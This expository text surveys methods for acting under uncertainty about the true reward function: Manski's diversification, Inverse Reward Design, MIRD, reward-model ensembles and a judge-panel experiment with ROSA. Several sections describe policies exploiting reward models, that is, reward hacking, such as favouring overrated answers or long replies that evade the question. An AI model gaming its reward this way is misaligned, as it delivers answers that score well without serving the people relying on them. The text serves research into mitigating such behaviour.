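The economist Charles Manski argues for variety when a planner chooses treatments for many people. The probabilities in the regret-limiting mixture then become shares of the population. If the average gain from giving someone A instead of B lies between L and U, where L is negative and U is positive, the share that gets A is

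q = U / (U − L),

which is 62.5 per cent in the running example, where the gain is 10 under R1 and −6 under R2.

A planner who divides a large population actually achieves the average regret, so the dispute over whether a coin toss protects anyone doesn't arise.

The division also produces evidence. If the planner assigns people at random, the first group's results work like those of a clinical trial, and the planner can use them to recalculate the shares for the next group. If the results raise the lower limit of the range from −6 to −2 and leave the upper limit at 10, the share that gets A rises to 83 per cent. If the lower limit rises above zero, everyone gets A. Manski calls this adaptive diversification. He stresses that no group has to make a sacrifice for later ones, since each group gets the division that limits its own regret.

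A planner who trusts the probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 would object that learning requires giving B to far fewer people. In a population of a million, giving B to 1,000 people lowers expected reward by 5,200 units, while giving it to 375,000 lowers it by 1.95 million. The case for large shares therefore depends on minimax regret rather than on the value of information, and like that rule, it is sensitive to extreme candidates.

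Another objection is that similar people receive different treatments. Manski replies that they are treated equally beforehand, because everyone has the same chance of each treatment, but he grants that they are not treated equally afterwards. The alternative, giving everyone the same treatment, risks being wrong about all of them at once.

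## What happens when the true reward function is not among the candidates

Giving A to some people and B to others protects a population only if at least one of the two is good for it. Each does well under the candidate reward function where the other does badly, but both could do badly under a function that nobody considered. Suppose the true function is R3, which is not among the candidates, and under which A and B are each worth −20 and C is worth 3. An agent that always takes A then earns −20. So do the regret-limiting mixture, the set of A and B, any number of draws from ROSA's policy, and the maximin mixture, which guarantees 3.75 only if the true function is one of the candidates.

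Maximin for an agent that can't randomize is the only rule so far that picks C, and it does so by luck, because it chooses C based on C's rewards under R1 and R2. A quantilizer doesn't need a list of candidates, but the one described earlier would still average −12.3 under R3, the same as the distribution its designer trusted.

Listing R3 as a candidate would have helped some agents more than others. If an agent gives R3 a probability of ε and scales down the other two probabilities in proportion, A's expected score is 7 − 27ε and C's is 3, so an averaging agent takes C only if ε is above about 0.15. An agent that offers a pair replaces B with C once ε is above about 0.04. If there is room for three options and the chooser makes no mistakes, adding C does no harm and raises the expected score at any positive ε. This is a modest argument for keeping a safe compromise in a set even when it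 is not the best option under any candidate. Letting the chooser decline every option gives similar protection if declining is harmless.

Watching an expert won't necessarily reveal the omission. Suppose an expert with R3 takes C ten times in a row, and the agent interprets these choices using the noisy-expert model with β = 0.1. C is slightly more likely under R2 than under R1 (0.32 against 0.27), so the probability of R2 rises from 0.3 to 0.75. The agent then switches from A to B, which is just as bad. The ten choices have a probability of about one in 80,000 under R2 and one in six under R3, but Bayes' rule only compares the listed candidates with each other. A designer has to look at the unnormalized likelihoods to see how badly every candidate fits.

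### Treating a written reward as evidence

One remedy is to add candidates for everything the designer never tested. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) does this for handwritten reward functions. In its example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward function that works well on grass and dirt, but never thinks about lava. A robot that optimizes her function as written may later drive through lava, because the function doesn't penalize it.

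Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers tend to write functions that lead to good behaviour in the training environment. Let G(p, r) be the return under r, in that environment, of an agent that optimizes the written function p. The probability that a designer whose true reward function is r writes p is then

P(p | r) = exp(β G(p, r)) / Σ exp(β G(p′, r)),

where the sum runs over all the functions p′ that the designer could have written, and β measures how good the designer is at this task. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over the true function.

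The training environment contains no lava, so two candidates that differ only in the value of lava have the same G for every written function. They therefore have the same likelihood, and their relative probabilities stay the same as in the prior. The robot ends up confident about the value of grass and dirt but completely uncertain about the value of lava.

The sum takes a lot of computation because every term requires solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues either estimate it from a random sample of written functions or use a shortcut. In the shortcut, they work out how an agent would behave in training under Alice's function, pretend that Alice gave β demonstrations of this behaviour, and apply inverse reinforcement learning.

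This posterior doesn't help an averaging agent much. If lava is as likely to be good as bad, its average value is zero, and the robot still takes a shortcut through it. Suppose A and B both involve a chemical that was absent whenever the designer tested the reward function, and that its value could be anything from −30 to 30. If the distribution is symmetric, A still averages 7 and an averaging agent still takes it. A maximin agent takes C, because A and B could each be worth −30. It will do so as long as A and B are bad enough under some candidate on its list, even if R3 itself isn't on the list.

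Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore plan for the worst case over a sample of reward functions from the posterior. They can find the worst function for a whole route, or find the worst one separately for every step. The second version is more cautious because the adversary can change the reward function along the way. It was also substantially more robust in their tests. They suspect that this is because the sample is small. One sampled function that makes lava bad is enough to protect a single step, but protecting a whole route requires one function that is bad for every doubtful terrain at once. (*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), a later extension, describes the aim as choosing actions whose rewards have low variance, which isn't quite the same, since a certain disaster has no variance.)

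Worst-case planning also needs a common zero point for the candidates. If the robot sets the value of its starting position to zero under every candidate, it tends to stay there when it is very unsure about the reward. The average features from training worked best as the zero point, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps and the robot could usually find a familiar kind of route.

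### The unforeseen terrain

The test maps were grids with 5 per cent lava, 66.5 per cent dirt and 28.5 per cent grass, while the training map had 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues counted how often the robot entered lava, and compared their method with a robot that optimized the written reward literally. They tried four versions:

- The robot has a feature for each terrain, including lava, but the designer has never had a reason to set the weight for lava.
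- The robot has two sensors that agree in training. In the test, lava looks like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other.
- The robot sees only 50 numbers for each cell, whose distribution depends on the terrain. The designer fits a reward to these numbers from examples of dirt, grass and target.
- The robot sees the same numbers, but the designer first trains a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, and then rewards the labels.

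Their robot reliably avoided lava in the first two versions and did similarly in the third. The fourth was much harder for both robots. On a map with several lava cells, the classifier has a good chance of labeling at least one of them as the target. The robot then has to work out its uncertainty about lava from labels that include no lava category.

The experiment compares a literal robot with one that has both a posterior and a worst-case planner, so it doesn't measure what each part contributes. It also favours caution, because the new terrain is always bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as carefully as it avoids lava. A soft-robust planner, such as the one by Javed and colleagues, could accept more risk, but it couldn't tell gold from lava either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect asking the designer to be the key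 to solving this.

Their method still depends on its list of candidates, though the list is much longer than before. They warn that it can't work well unless the prior covers a reasonable approximation of the true function. If the robot described terrain by its red, green and blue colour values, for example, probably no weighted sum of the three would represent what Alice wants.

### When two sources contradict each other

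When evidence comes from two sources, such as Alice's words and her past choices between toast and cake, Bayes' rule multiplies their likelihoods. If one likelihood rests on a wrong model of Alice, the result can be absurd. Suppose her words have a probability of 0.9 if she wants toast, 0.01 if pasta and 0.00001 if cake, and her choices have the same probabilities with toast and cake swapped. With equal priors, the agent becomes 85 per cent sure that she wants pasta, which neither source suggests.

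To get a broader distribution in such cases, Krasheninnikov and colleagues use a method called Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD). It takes two reward functions and combines the behaviour they lead to instead of their numbers:

1. Draw a share b between 0 and 1 at random.
2. Simulate a set of trajectories. Each comes from an agent that optimizes the first reward function with probability b, and the second otherwise.
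3. Apply inverse reinforcement learning to all of them, as if one person had produced them. The resulting reward function is one draw from the combined distribution.
4. Repeat with a new b.

Because the inferred reward function reproduces the average behaviour in the simulated set, an agent that optimizes it visits each feature about as often as a mixture of the two original agents would. Return is linear in these visits, so the agent's true return can't be lower than that of the worse original agent. The proof assumes that all the agents plan with the same amount of noise. Unusually, the guarantee holds even when the true reward function is not among the candidates, as long as it is a weighted sum of the same features. But if the two sources are R1 and R2 and the truth is R3, the guaranteed reward is only −20.

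MIRD can also leave out sensible compromises. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe an assistant booking one of four flights: a nine-hour flight for $1, a five-hour flight for $2, a two-hour flight for $6 or a one-hour flight for $9. Alice says she wants the shortest flight, but she has usually taken cheap ones. MIRD's reward functions lead to some mixture of the $1 and $9 flights, although someone who cares about both time and money might well prefer the $2 flight.

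A variant called MIRD-IF allows each source to be right about some features and wrong about others. It simulates agents for every combination of weights that takes each feature's weight from one source or the other. In the flight example, one combination puts a low weight on both cost and time, and an agent with those weights picks the $2 flight.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared the two methods in a small simulated kitchen. The agent can turn flour into pasta, or into dough and then into cake or toast, and no step is reversible. One source assigned a reward of 3 to cake, the other assigned 3 to toast, and both assigned 1 to pasta. To choose its actions, the agent subtracted a penalty for any future reward that an action would put out of reach, averaged over the combined distribution. With MIRD, it made dough, which kept cake and toast possible but ruled out pasta. With MIRD-IF, it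 left the flour unused, because both sources could be wrong about the food they rated highest, in which case pasta would be best.

Which behaviour is better depends on how wrong the sources are, and the agent can't know that. A broader distribution is more likely to include the true function, but gives the agent less reason to act. For example, under a standard Gaussian combination of two sources, the agent refused to bake a cake because the combined distribution gave cake a 22 per cent chance of having a negative value, even though both sources favoured cake, with values of 1 and about 0.1.

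Combining behaviour also reduces the problem of scale, where a larger reward overrides a smaller one. When one source valued toast at 1 and the other valued cake at between 0.01 and 0.7, this happened least often with MIRD and MIRD-IF. However, both methods sometimes made the agent do nothing, and the comparison used one toy environment with five random seeds.

### Ensembles of reward models

Researchers use ensembles of reward models in the hope that when a policy finds an answer that one model overrates, the others will score it correctly. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this using a reward model with 7 billion parameters as the true reward function. They used it to label pairs of answers, then trained five much smaller models on these labels, mostly with 44 million parameters each. They trained all five on the same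 data and varied only the random seed. In some runs, they flipped 25 per cent of the labels to imitate disagreement between people.

They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. They then drew up to 12,500 answers per prompt and kept the one with the highest combined score. All three methods gave a higher final true reward than using one of the small models alone, by about 30 per cent with clean labels and up to about 75 per cent with noisy ones. With noisy labels, selecting by the mean eventually lowered the true reward as the number of answers grew, but selecting by the minimum or with the variance penalty did not.

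In training with PPO, the two cautious methods reduced this problem but removed it only when combined with a small penalty (coefficient 0.01) for moving away from the original model. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which greatly reduced performance. With noisy labels, the spread among the five models grew to about 2.5 times its initial size when the policy trained on the mean, but to only about 1.2 times with the variance penalty. Training on the mean evidently led the policy towards answers that only some of the models overrated, which may explain why caution helped.

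This is good evidence for caution when models make different errors. But the experiment defined the large model as the true reward function, so it couldn't reveal mistakes that human labels would pass on to every member of the ensemble.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, looked for such common mistakes using human preference data. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. The sizes ranged from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data. For example, the middle-sized models judged helpfulness with an average accuracy of 68.5 per cent and a standard deviation of 0.4.

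The reward models disagreed much more about the answers that a policy selects. When two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time, on both summaries and helpfulness. Models from the same pretraining run agreed more, but partly because they made the same mistakes. Ensembles of five models from different pretraining runs therefore did better than ensembles whose models differed only in fine-tuning, and both did better than single models. Eisenstein and colleagues found that using the minimum reward across an ensemble worked less well than using the mean, the median, or the mean minus one standard deviation, so the minimum may not work as well in other settings as it did in the earlier study.

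Some errors remained even with the best ensembles. Policies trained for factual summaries wrote summaries that were too short, policies trained for summary quality wrote too much, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats. In one example, every ensemble member gave a good score to a long reply that didn't answer the question.

Adding more members does not remove an error that they all share. Suppose each member's error is the sum of a shared part and an individual part, all independent and each with variance 1. A single member's error then has variance 2. The error of the mean has variance 1 + 1/5 = 1.2 with five members and 1.02 with fifty, and it never falls below 1. The spread among the members measures only the individual part. If all five members score A at 10 when it is worth −20, the mean and minimum are both 10 and the standard deviation is zero, so no way of combining their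 scores can reveal the error.

Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computing resources that ensembles need. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), one model with three separate output layers reached about the same true reward as three full models, although a larger model again stood in for the true reward. However, *UMM-RM* (2025) cites an earlier comparison in which giving each member its own small set of adapted weights worked better against reward hacking than giving each its own output layer. This fits the results of Eisenstein and colleagues, since members that share less have fewer errors in common. Sharing more of the model may therefore reduce the independence that makes an ensemble useful.

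### A panel of eight judges

GX-Chen and colleagues compared several of these criteria in 2026. They again trained Gemma 2 2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, on competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. Each problem came with eight judges, and each judge scored an answer 1 if it matched that judge's target and 0 otherwise. Depending on the run, six, three or one of the eight targets were correct, and the model wasn't told which.

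GX-Chen and colleagues trained the model with ROSA, which rewards a set of draws for the best score under each judge, and with three alternatives that combine each answer's eight scores into one. Standard training used the mean. The other two, taken from Coste and colleagues, used the minimum and the mean minus one standard deviation.

ROSA was more robust to wrong judges than all three alternatives. GX-Chen and colleagues then tested the models, without further training, on AIME 2025, a harder mathematics competition. ROSA again had the higher pass@k.

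The definitions of the alternatives explain part of this. They give the correct answer the following rewards:

| Correct judges | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 3 of 8 | 0.375 | 0 | −0.11 |
| 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 0 | −0.21 |

The minimum score can't distinguish between answers here, because no answer can match two different targets, so every answer's minimum is 0. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean gives a lower score to an answer that some but fewer than half of the judges accept than to one that none accept. With only three correct judges, the right answer is penalized in this way. Both methods suit reward models that give roughly similar scores, unlike the judges in this panel.

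Maximizing the mean is a stronger alternative to ROSA. If three judges are correct and the other five all have different targets, the correct answer has the highest mean, so an ideal averaging agent would always give it. By its formula, ROSA's optimal policy for eight draws would give it only 27 per cent of the time. ROSA's advantage over the mean must therefore come from how the training works in practice, not from a better optimum for single answers. One possible explanation is that a small model can learn to solve problems but can't predict arbitrary wrong targets. Most of its reward would then come from the correct judges, and ROSA would work much like ordinary best-of-n training.

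In every run at least one judge was correct, so the true reward function was always among the candidates. If every judge had been wrong, ROSA would have given credit only to wrong answers, just as it covers A and B when the truth is R3. The experiment also used only one small model, on problems with definite answers. A larger model might be better at learning what the wrong judges reward, and its performance could suffer more as a result.

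The experiment also doesn't show what happens when wrong judges agree with one another, as the reward models of Eisenstein and colleagues did. Suppose the five wrong judges have the same target. The wrong answer then has a mean of 0.625 and the correct one 0.375, so an averaging agent always gives the wrong answer. ROSA's optimal policy for eight draws gives the correct answer 48 per cent of the time, so only about one set of eight draws in 200 contains no correct answer.

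That is a large advantage if someone can recognize the correct answer, as pass@k assumes. A user who sees only one draw gets a wrong answer slightly more than half the time. A user who sees all eight but relies on the panel's majority to choose between them will choose wrongly more than 99 per cent of the time.
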